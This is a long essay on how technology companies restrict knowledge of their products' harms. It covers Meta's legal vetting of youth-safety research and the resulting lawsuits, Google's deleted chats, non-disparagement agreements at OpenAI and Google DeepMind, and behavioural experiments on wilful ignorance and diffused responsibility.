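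Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Stone said the company had approved more than 180 studies on subjects that included harm to young people. Sattizahn answered that the number meant nothing if lawyers had pruned the studies. Meta has not said how many proposals it refused. The company also told The Washington Post that privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That would justify some deletions, but it fits the German case less well because, by Sattizahn's account, the mother was in the room and wanted her son to keep talking.

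Both witnesses had left Meta, and Senator Chuck Grassley said the company had fired Sattizahn six months after he complained that it was breaking children's privacy law. Sattizahn may have held a grudge over his dismissal, though Meta had rated him as exceeding expectations in a review earlier that year.

Sattizahn said that after 2021 Meta moved sensitive research into closed areas, and he could no longer take safety data to colleagues on other products who needed it. He mentioned this only briefly, but it may have been the most important change for the rest of Meta's staff. He said researchers elsewhere in the company were very good at making products look and work better, but were not thinking about safety "because they're told not to". An engineer on Facebook Groups who read everything available to her would have learned which designs people liked, but probably little about whether they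 were safe.

Top managers may also have distanced themselves from the research. Before 2021, Sattizahn had prepared slides for meetings at which teams briefed Zuckerberg in person. Afterwards, he said, managers told researchers only that work had gone "up the chain", explaining that they did not want a record of Zuckerberg reviewing sensitive information. If so, the practice limited the evidence of what Zuckerberg knew, though he may still have learned of the findings.

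### What the courts decided

In October 2025, in a case that the District of Columbia brought against Meta, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that the company could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers about their findings on teenagers. She applied the crime-fraud exception because she thought the lawyers had been trying to limit Meta's liability. Meta said that these were routine discussions between lawyers and clients, and that nobody had deleted any research findings. The ruling is the closest a court has come to deciding whether Meta's lawyers altered or deleted research, but it required less proof than a verdict, and no jury has ruled on the question.

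In one of two jury verdicts against Meta in March 2026, jurors in Santa Fe found that the company had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The state can collect these penalties, of up to $5,000 per violation, only if the violations were wilful, so what Meta knew was central to the case.

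Jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Zuckerberg played down many of his own researchers' findings (Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*). Asked about image filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery, he said he had not found the examples people gave him to be "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful", Fortune (2026) reports. He may have been right about the examples, but it is hard for a chief executive to argue that the evidence was too weak if his company has been refusing to collect better evidence.

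A day after the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used both companies' services since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies said they would appeal.

The largest case, in which Volichenko testified about Instagram's reminders, ended without a verdict. The states told jurors in Oakland that Meta had hidden its research (The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026)), and the company denied that it had set out to addict children (The Straits Times' *Meta rejects allegations it sought to hook children as landmark trial begins* (2026)). On 26 August, about a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*) in a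 deal covering 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories (News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026)).

The settlement, about a twelfth of Meta's 2025 revenue, leaves undecided whether Meta hid research. Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought this very unlikely, but a company facing even a small chance of it might settle a case it expected to win.

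According to the Associated Press, Meta also agreed to a daily time limit for children, no push notifications during school hours, better parental controls and "robust" checks on users' ages. The age checks will require Meta to collect information about users' ages that, by Savage's account, it had avoided learning. None of the other terms that the Associated Press lists affects how Meta conducts its research or which employees may read it.

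### Google's vanishing chats

Google's lawyers had worried about written evidence for much longer, though mainly in connection with competition law. In 2008 Kent Walker and another executive sent a memo asking employees to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects and not to speculate about whether something was legal. Google also set its internal chat tool to delete messages after a day unless somebody chose to keep them. The New York Times described the memo in 2024, after the government and the games company Epic had obtained many such documents for their lawsuits.

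In a training course called "Communicate with Care", Google taught staff to avoid phrases that would look bad in an antitrust case, such as those about crushing competitors or dominating a market. It also taught them to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive business matters, mark the emails as privileged and ask for advice. Sometimes the lawyer never replied, which suggests that the senders did not expect advice.

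Some of this is sensible. A junior engineer who jokes that a deal "kills the competition" may know nothing about the deal, and a lawyer could spend days explaining the remark to a jury. But a company that expects a lawsuit has a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence. Google let individual employees decide which chats to keep, even after telling them to preserve documents for the lawsuits.

Three federal judges criticised Google for failing to preserve employees' chats. James Donato, who heard Epic's case, called Google's conduct "a frontal assault on the fair administration of justice" and told the jury that it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against Google in December 2023. Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes"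 to avoid leaving a paper trail. He did not penalise Google for this because he had found against it without the chats, but he warned that it might not be so lucky next time. Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025, also criticised its misuse of legal privilege. She too decided that she did not need to impose a penalty.

Google said it took its duty to preserve documents seriously and had produced millions of them. In 2023 it stopped letting employees who had to preserve documents turn off their chat history.

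These cases concerned competition, so they provide little evidence about whether Google hid research on harm to users. They do show that rules adopted with the courts in mind also limit what colleagues can learn. An engineer who joins a team a month later cannot read chats that were deleted after 24 hours, and deliberately vague documents are as unclear to her as to a prosecutor.

### Research on jobs

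A worker who loses a job to automation can rarely sue the company that made the software, so fear of lawsuits alone would give companies little reason to control research on how their products affect jobs.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), OpenAI researchers and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

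Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because it was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, it should "build solutions" as well as publish research about problems. A spokesman told Wired that OpenAI had hired its first chief economist in 2024 and had since widened its economic research, which included work on where disruption might occur.

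Both accounts may be accurate, since a team can grow while the range of conclusions it can easily publish narrows. Apart from Cunningham's message, Wired relied on anonymous sources, and its report did not identify a finished study that OpenAI had suppressed. Kwon's argument has a weakness, because a company that wants to solve a problem needs to know how big it is, and publishing an estimate would let outside economists check it.

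Amazon's case concerns plans more than research. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which the company's robotics team aimed to automate 75% of Amazon's operations. The team expected Amazon to avoid hiring about 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033, when it expected the company to sell twice as many products. Amazon could avoid this hiring without dismissing anyone, so warehouse workers would have no way to see the effect from the warehouse floor.

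The documents also suggested avoiding words such as "automation" and "AI" in favour of "advanced technology", and using "cobot", which implies that a robot works alongside people. They also discussed taking part in more community events, such as parades, to improve Amazon's image in places that might lose jobs.

Amazon told the newspaper that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's views rather than its overall hiring strategy. It denied that executives had been told to avoid those words, and said its community work was unrelated to automation. It also pointed out that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but seasonal hiring does not contradict a plan for 2033.

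OpenAI and Amazon had little reason to fear lawsuits over these subjects. OpenAI may have been concerned about its reputation and regulation, and Amazon about towns that had welcomed its warehouses partly for the jobs. Zuckerberg's email of September 2021 also suggests a concern other than lawsuits, because its public passages discuss bad press and do not mention legal action.

### Does liability discourage research?

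Sattizahn's testimony and the lawyers' messages suggest that it did at Meta. Other companies would learn the same lesson from the history of the states' case. According to the Associated Press, the investigation that led to the lawsuit followed press reports in 2021 that Meta knew about harm to teenagers. Haugen had copied the Meta researchers' written findings, and the company paid $17 billion five years later.

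Lawyers who advise companies to do the research anyway also have a good argument, because negligence depends on what a company should have known as well as on what it knew. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case brought by a worker who had handled asbestos, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Avoiding research also leaves evidence, and the lawyer who wrote "that's great" has probably done Meta more damage than an honest answer about children's ages would have.

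In the mapping company's example, if a court punishes deliberate avoidance as severely as knowledge, the damages without a study rise from $20 million to $60 million, and the expected cost of doing nothing rises from $2 million to $6 million. Studying and fixing the problem for $3.6 million is then the cheapest choice. The two claims are therefore compatible, because liability discourages research when managers expect nobody to find out that they avoided it and encourages it when they expect to be caught.

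The Los Angeles case offers a small natural comparison, in which studying harm less did not keep companies from being sued. Zuckerberg had written in 2021 that YouTube buried its head in the sand and that Snap might not be able to afford much research. The same woman sued Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, and YouTube lost alongside Meta. YouTube's share of the damages was less than half of Meta's, possibly because it had fewer embarrassing documents, but the woman had also used the two services differently.

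American law could reduce the conflict by limiting the use of a company's internal research as evidence against it. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent, because judges do not want to discourage repairs. No general rule gives the same protection to a company's study of its own products, and most courts have refused to create one. The drawback of such a rule is that it would have kept much of Meta's research from juries in 2026.

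This evidence does not show how common the practice is. Sattizahn told senators that he had not heard of any other technology company deferring to its lawyers in this way and called the culture "pure Meta". But he had worked only at Meta and Sony's PlayStation business, and knew about other companies through colleagues. Studies that companies never commission leave little trace, so almost all known cases come from companies that did the research and then lost control of it.

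Limits on written research probably affect employees outside the research team more than managers. A lawyer who fears legal discovery objects to a written report but may accept a researcher describing the same finding to a vice president by phone. Engineers on other teams, however, depend on what people write down.

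## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

An agreement that stops employees from talking to outsiders can also keep information from their colleagues. An engineer who cannot read her colleagues' research may still learn about it from a newspaper if one of them talks to a reporter, which is how most Google employees learned about Dragonfly.

### How news travels back into a company

Suppose the mapping company's researcher tells a reporter that people use the location service to follow former partners. The reporter looks for a document or a second employee to confirm it, then publishes. Somebody posts the article in a company chat, and the engineer who maintains the service reads it. She learns more from it than her managers told her, though it may leave things out.

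A confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement can keep information from becoming public if it deters a researcher from calling a reporter, or leads a second employee to refuse to confirm what the reporter already suspects.

The formula for leaks in the HP Labs study applies here too. Suppose ten people know about the stalking and each has a 5% chance of talking. The chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If an agreement cuts each person's chance to 1%, that falls to about 10%. But if the newspaper needs two sources, the chance of getting them falls from about 9% to 0.4%, so making each person five times less likely to talk makes the story about twenty times less likely to appear.

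If 200 people know the secret, the newspaper has a 60% chance of finding two sources even with the agreement. So agreements matter most when the company has already limited a secret to a small group. The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, but one person who talks may encourage others.

### What each kind of agreement forbids

A confidentiality clause forbids an employee to disclose information that the company keeps private, whether or not it is flattering. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, and it can apply even to publicly known facts. The former DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori said in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) that a consultancy had advised Google against supplying AI tools under its Israeli contract. The press had already reported this advice, so little about it was still confidential, but a non-disparagement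 clause could cover her repeating it. It could also cover her remark that she was "so disgusted by Google", which disclosed no company information.

Companies usually ban leaking through internal policy, and the penalty is dismissal, as Kent Walker reminded Google's staff in 2019. They cannot dismiss former employees, so they rely on contract clauses that still apply after the job ends, and would have to go to court to enforce them.

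American law makes exceptions to confidentiality agreements for particular subjects. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, forbids companies to use these agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not to a journalist, to report a suspected breach of the law. Labour law protects most non-managers who discuss their pay and working conditions, and California restricts clauses that would stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts at work, such as harassment. Selling a location service that some people misuse probably breaks no law, so none of these exceptions would clearly help the researcher talk to a newspaper.

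She might be better protected in the United Kingdom, where the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes an agreement void to the extent that it would prevent a "protected disclosure". That includes information that a worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The danger need not involve a breach of the law, so the stalking might qualify. The Act sets stricter conditions for telling a newspaper than for telling an employer or regulator. Among other things, the worker must not be acting for personal gain, and must normally have raised the matter elsewhere first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

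The Act covers information rather than opinion, so it would not help someone who only said that Google should not work with armies. It also requires that a future danger be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), which concerned a possible future breach of the law, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe might therefore get no protection.

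### What companies have good reason to protect

Nondisclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and most of what they cover is uncontroversial. Customers want their data and plans kept private, as HP Labs' clients did. An employee who publishes a way to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot helps people who want those instructions. A colleague who reports harassment should be able to trust that the details will not end up online.

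A non-disparagement clause is harder to defend than a confidentiality clause. A company can already sue over false statements that damage its reputation, and a confidentiality clause protects its secrets, so a non-disparagement clause adds only a ban on opinions and on true statements about things that are already public.

Companies can defend non-disparagement agreements on the grounds that defamation suits are slow and expensive, and that few employers would want to pay someone who attacks them in public. After a dispute, both sides may also prefer silence. For example, a dismissed manager might accept a payment and promise not to criticise the company if it promises not to criticise her to future employers. But these reasons support agreements with current employees and mutual settlements much better than they support a lifelong, one-sided promise that a recruit makes before starting work.

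### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Employees of start-ups often accept lower salaries in return for equity, which can be worth millions. Business Insider reports that an employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

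OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the company handling OpenAI's equity and gave it very broad powers. His signature does not prove he knew how staff used those powers when employees left.

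On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticising the company. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It released everyone who had signed the clause, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles.

The ban on mentioning the agreement probably did the most to keep other staff ignorant, because former employees could not warn current ones about what they would have to sign. It also made it hard to tell whether a former employee who had not criticised OpenAI had no complaints or was keeping a promise. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that month, estimated that over 500 people might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported being released.

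One person wrote under the post that even after the release it was unclear whether they could mention it, so they asked OpenAI for permission first. Another had signed assuming that OpenAI could not mean to sue over a true and reasonable remark, and lawyers later advised that the agreement was probably unenforceable. One reason, according to a comment on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, is that under general contract law a company usually cannot impose surprise terms without giving something in return, and these employees had already earned their equity. The commenter had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ.

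Confidentiality agreements remained, and in June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from DeepMind published an open letter complaining that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. They argued that whistleblower protections did not help because these focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details. They could hardly give details they had promised to keep secret, but outsiders could not judge the complaint without them.

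Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, claiming the agreements kept staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

In January 2026 OpenAI published a revised policy on raising concerns (OpenAI, 2026). It forbids retaliation, allows anonymous reports and covers concerns about the "societal impact" of the company's technology as well as misconduct. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the Berlin-based AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls it the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter,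 according to The Information.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) limits the handling of a report to people "with a legitimate need to know". This protects the person who made the report, but colleagues will not normally hear about the concern. An employee who reports a problem internally rather than to a newspaper may get it fixed without anyone on the next team learning that it existed.

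### The dispute at Google DeepMind

On 3 November 2026 The Washington Post reported that some of Google DeepMind's London employees had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after they left. The newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Nobody has disclosed how many people signed such a contract.

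Many employees seem to have learned about the clause from the news, although it was in the contracts they had signed. Liguori told the BBC in October that she was breaking a lifelong ban on criticising Google, and colleagues then checked their contracts and found similar wording. Dozens joined an internal discussion, in which some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984* (Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026)). Employees may not have read the clause closely, or may have forgotten it.

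One of the two employees told the Post that the public deserves to know about AI's harms, and that speaking out is often the only way people find out about them (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

A Google executive told staff that the company does not enforce the clause against former employees. A spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extend the ban beyond employment and that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Employees also wanted Google to change existing contracts, but it had not done so.

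Their worry is reasonable, since a future executive could take a different view. English courts sometimes hold a company to a promise that people have relied on, but a former employee would need to go through a lawsuit to find out whether a court would do so. Google's assurance also doesn't protect current employees, who know the most about what the company is doing now.

Google might find the clause difficult to enforce. British law would override it for protected disclosures, and suing a researcher for warning the public about AI would bring Google more bad publicity than most warnings. One employee told the Post that if Google cannot enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Lawyers may instead have copied standard wording into thousands of contracts without anyone reconsidering it, but the clause would have much the same effect on an employee reading her contract.

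*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December Google was looking to amend the old contracts too. Steinhorn credits Liguori's campaign but does not say who told her about the plan. Liguori told her that no other leading AI laboratory has such a restrictive clause, and that "criticism is not disparagement". Steinhorn describes the clause as covering any negative opinion, and a contract can define disparagement that broadly even if Liguori's distinction is sound. Google may also have been trying to calm the office before its 1,200 employees voted on whether to join a union.

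### Whom the clauses deter

Many Google employees still criticised the company in 2026. Besides the hundreds who signed the April letter, several attacked the Pentagon agreement in the press or on social media, Fortune (2026) reports. Liguori spoke to Bloomberg while she still worked at Google, according to IBTimes UK. In September two DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI (Kanchwala, *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*). Alex Turner published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a long account of his failed campaign inside the company.

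These cases show that a clause does not silence everyone, but they tell us little about how many people it does silence, because there is no record of those who decide against calling a reporter. The reports also confirm the lifelong ban only for some London staff, so some of these critics may never have agreed to it.

Most of those who spoke at length under their own names had resigned or were about to, so they weren't risking their jobs. AI researchers can also find new jobs unusually easily. Most of those who stayed either signed a letter with hundreds of others or spoke anonymously, as both of the Post's sources did. Andreas Kirsch, who also resigned, wrote that DeepMind staff were scared to speak publicly about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. He had recently worked there, but he was also campaigning against the company.

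A clause can deter people even if the company would never enforce it. If an employee thinks there is a 1% chance that Google would sue her and that a lawsuit would cost her £300,000, speaking out has an expected cost of £3,000, and she gains nothing personally. Liguori told Ette Media that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". After Liguori tested them and an executive promised not to sue former staff, her colleagues had reason to put the chance of a lawsuit well below 1%.

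OpenAI's agreements provide better evidence of deterrence because they came with a much larger threat. Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed. If 500 people signed and each had a 0.14% chance of telling a reporter about the agreement, there was a 50% chance that at least one would. Yet the terms do not seem to have reached the press until May 2024. Some people may have thought the agreement was normal or not newsworthy, but fear of losing equity plausibly kept many others quiet.

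Employees with the most to disclose may also be the easiest to identify. No individual stands out when 600 employees object to a contract that newspapers have already described, but if the press reports a detail of a secret project that only ten people had access to, their managers have ten people to question.

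## Choosing not to know

Sofia Liguori may have known nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined Google because she had missed the story. Another new employee might have seen the headline and decided not to read on because she had just accepted the job and did not want a reason to regret it. That would be wilful ignorance, which means avoiding easily available information because it would be unwelcome.

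If a colleague asked about Nimbus, both employees would say they didn't know much about it. Researchers have mostly used laboratory games to tell such people apart, since in a game they can make information freely available and count who declines it.

### The unread payoff

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had students divide money with an anonymous partner who had no say. Option A gave the student $6 and the partner $1, and option B gave each $5. When students could see all the amounts, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that their partner would get $4 more.

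Other students saw only their own payoffs, still $6 for A and $5 for B. They knew that the partner's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both. They could click a button to find out for free which version they were playing, but 44% did not. In the version where A hurt the partner, everyone who had not clicked chose A, and the share of all students choosing B fell to 37%.

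A student who would choose B on learning that A hurt the partner loses an average of 50 cents by clicking, because there is a one in two chance of giving up a dollar. The partner gains an average of $2. Students who did not click kept the 50 cents without having to see themselves take it from anyone.

Some of them may not have bothered to click the button. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the partner's payoffs and one that did not. Students had to open one of them, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. The replication is reassuring, but only 54 students took part, and half of them were recipients.

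Many researchers have since run versions of the game. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu reports that 55% of participants chose generously when researchers told them the consequences, compared with 39% when they could choose whether to know. Eight of the 22 papers in the analysis were unpublished (Reynolds, 2023, *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?*), which reduces the risk that journals' preference for striking results inflated the effect. Most of the studies took place in Germany and the United States.

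The share who stayed ignorant varied widely around the average, from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua (2025) list in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. They also cite experiments with Norwegian participants, with donations and with trust games that found no effect.

### Excuses and inattention

Vu and colleagues argue that at least some participants wanted an excuse to be selfish. People who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more generous than people whom the researchers told without offering a choice. If distraction were the only reason for not looking, the two groups should have behaved alike. In some of the studies that Reynolds describes, between 20% and 40% of participants said they would pay to stay ignorant.

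However, a participant who does not press the button has no reason to choose B, which pays them a dollar less and is no more likely to help the partner. An inattentive participant will therefore appear as selfish as one who wanted an excuse.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, separated these motives by having 878 people make several decisions over about ten days. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% did not look at what the charity would get. When they divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20.4% still did not look. In a third version, one option was plainly better for a charity, and looking would have told participants which, yet 13.5% didn't bother.

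Only about a fifth of those who stayed ignorant in the first version behaved as if they wanted an excuse. They looked at the information when their own money was not at stake, and they were generous when they could not avoid seeing it. A third ignored the information in every version, which suggests inattention, and another 19% seemed to dislike trade-offs of any kind. These proportions are rough because tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of choices, and because people who dropped out of the study tended to be less generous and less conscientious.

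An engineer's reason for ignoring a report matters to her employer. If she ignores a report on stalking because she has 200 unread emails, she might read a one-page summary, but she might avoid the summary too if she suspects what the report contains and would feel obliged to do something about it.

Small changes in how a choice is presented can also greatly affect how many people choose not to know. In an experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, ignorance was common when the computer hid the payoffs unless people asked for them. It fell when people had to choose either way, and fell further when the computer showed the payoffs unless they opted out. Much of the ignorance in these games therefore seems to reflect a weak preference, which people drop when staying ignorant would require them to act.

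### Why denial spreads among colleagues

In these games each person decides alone, whereas employees see how their colleagues react to bad news. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a group in which everyone receives the same bad news and can either accept it or explain it away. People in the model deny the news because their colleagues' behaviour changes what it means for them. They are not deferring to colleagues who they think know better, since nobody learns anything from anyone else's reaction.

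Suppose Ana and Ben are developing a new tracking feature at the mapping company, and their bonuses depend on how it turns out. Each person who pushes the feature forward adds 50 points to both bonuses if it is sound, and takes 50 points from both if it is dangerous, because the company will have to pay for the harm. The effort of pushing is as bad for that person as losing 20 points. At first both think there is a 90% chance that the feature is sound.

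Then a report shows that it is dangerous. Either of them can accept the report and stop, or explain it away and carry on. The outcome won't be clear for months, and until then they live with their expectations. Suppose that looking forward to a gain, or dreading a loss, counts 60% as much as the gain or loss itself.

If Ben accepts the report and stops, Ana loses nothing by accepting it too. If she explains it away, she uses 20 points of effort and loses 50 when the feature fails. Until then, she gains 60 points from the pleasure of expecting the 100 that a sound feature would have earned her. She ends up 10 points down, so accepting the report is better for her.

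If Ben carries on, Ana loses 50 points from his work whatever she does. If she accepts the report, she also loses 30 from months of dreading the failure, for a total of 80. If she explains the report away, she loses 20 from the effort and a total of 100 when the feature fails, but she has hope instead of dread. Because she habitually explains bad news away, she can't fully trust her own optimism and still allows a 10% chance that the feature is dangerous. She therefore expects to gain 80 points on average, and the hope is worth 48. Her total loss is 72, so she now does better to deny the problem.

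| Ana's result | Ben accepts the report | Ben explains it away |
|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts the report | 0 | −80 |
| Ana explains it away | −10 | −72 |

Ben is in the same position, so the pair can settle into either pattern. Neither has a reason to change if both accept the report or if both deny it, but each is 72 points worse off if both deny it.

Denial spreads here because Ben's denial hurts Ana. Bénabou shows that the effect reverses when a colleague's misplaced optimism does some good. For example, extra work on a harmless product may still earn a little money in a bad year. Ben's denial would then make the bad news easier for Ana to accept.

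The model also predicts that denial will spread most easily in groups whose members share the same fate and cannot easily leave. If a manager's decisions affect staff more than staff decisions affect the manager, staff will tend to copy the manager's attitude to bad news. In a variant where people choose whether to receive the news at all, avoidance spreads in a similar way if one person's ignorance makes everyone else's position riskier.

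Technology workers only partly fit these conditions. Shares that an employee forfeits by leaving early tie her to the company, but a good engineer can usually find another job. More importantly, the feature's harm to outsiders affects Ana in this model only if it also harms her, for example through a lawsuit, or if she cares about the people harmed. Otherwise, Ben's denial does not hurt her or push her towards denial. An engineer with a conscience could therefore be more vulnerable to contagious denial than an indifferent one, because her colleagues' work gives her more to dread.

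Bénabou's evidence from real organisations consists mainly of case studies and official investigations, such as those into the energy company Enron and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. When he wrote, nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole company. The model shows how sensible people could lead one another to dismiss a warning, but not how often this happens.

### Doing only part of the harm

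People can also know what is happening and still not feel responsible for it. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level, 450 volts.

In a variation of his obedience experiment that Milgram described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the volunteer did only a supporting task, such as reading out the questions, while an actor pressed the switch that seemed to give another man electric shocks. Of the 40 volunteers, 37 stayed to the end. Their smaller role did not keep them from hearing the man protest, but it made it easier for them to carry on.

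Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann found a similar pattern among Australian students in 1974. About half of those who only passed on the orders went to the end, compared with just over a quarter of those who pressed the switch themselves. Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's procedure in full, so Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009 stopped at 150 volts. At that point 70% of people were ready to continue, but Burger did not test the supporting role. Some of Milgram's volunteers may also have suspected that the shocks were fake.

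In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered people in Bonn €10 to agree to the killing of a real, healthy young mouse, after showing them a video of how it would die. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each person who agreed got €10, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, and all the mice died in every group.

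The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, so it saved some, but participants learned this only afterwards. People who doubted that their own refusal would save the mice were much more willing to take the money.

Falk and colleagues then replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one person keeping the money cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3% kept it. When the groups played again, knowing that the first donation had failed, the share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people who decided alone.

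In another 30 groups, people chose one after another and could see the choices made before theirs. Once someone had cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. An engineer who joins a project that already has fifty people may feel much like someone who chose late in one of these groups.

These experiments most closely resemble a company when a project needs only a few willing people and managers can easily replace anyone who refuses. When Google left Project Maven, the work continued without it. Someone who expects a project to continue without her has less reason to find out what it does, since knowing would make her feel worse without helping anyone. The AI engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed often placed responsibility further along the supply chain, and may partly have been reasoning this way.

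Unlike the participants in Bonn, Google's employees could talk to one another before they decided, which is how they organised against Maven. If a project depends on a few rare specialists, even one resignation might delay it by months.

### High pay and self-justification

A well-paid employee has more to lose by learning something that would make her want to resign. Bénabou cites experiments by Guy Mayraz in which people who stood to gain from a high price predicted higher prices than those who stood to gain from a low one. Mayraz paid both groups for accuracy, so letting their hopes affect their forecasts cost them money.

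Bénabou also draws on a study of the American housing bubble. Middle managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell when prices started to fall. If they had known that the market was about to collapse, they would hardly have put their own money into it. Enron employees held an average of 58% of their pension savings in company shares, and most never sold, although they could have at nearly any point.

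This evidence suggests that people whose income depends on a business may sincerely overrate it. None of it concerns technology workers, and the people in these examples ignored risks to themselves. An engineer who ignores a location service's effects on strangers risks much less of her own money, so she has less reason to check.

High pay may also have the opposite effect. An engineer with two years' salary in the bank is freer to find out something that might make her leave than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings. Showing which effect is stronger would require a study comparing people who do similar work for different pay.

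### What a ten-minute game leaves out

In the games, clicking the button gives a complete and correct answer within seconds, and the person who clicked can then prevent the harm for a dollar. At work, an engineer who opens a report on teenagers' mental health may have to spend an afternoon on disputed statistics and then find she has no power over the feature in question. Closing the report may be a reasonable decision about how to use her time.

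Participants in the original game know that there is a 50% chance that the selfish option hurts somebody, whereas an engineer may think there is a 1% chance that her component hurts anyone. According to Grossman and Hua, people avoid information more when the selfish choice is unlikely to do harm, so the games might understate how easily she ignores the question of whether it does. The money at stake is also much smaller in the laboratory, which could have the same effect.

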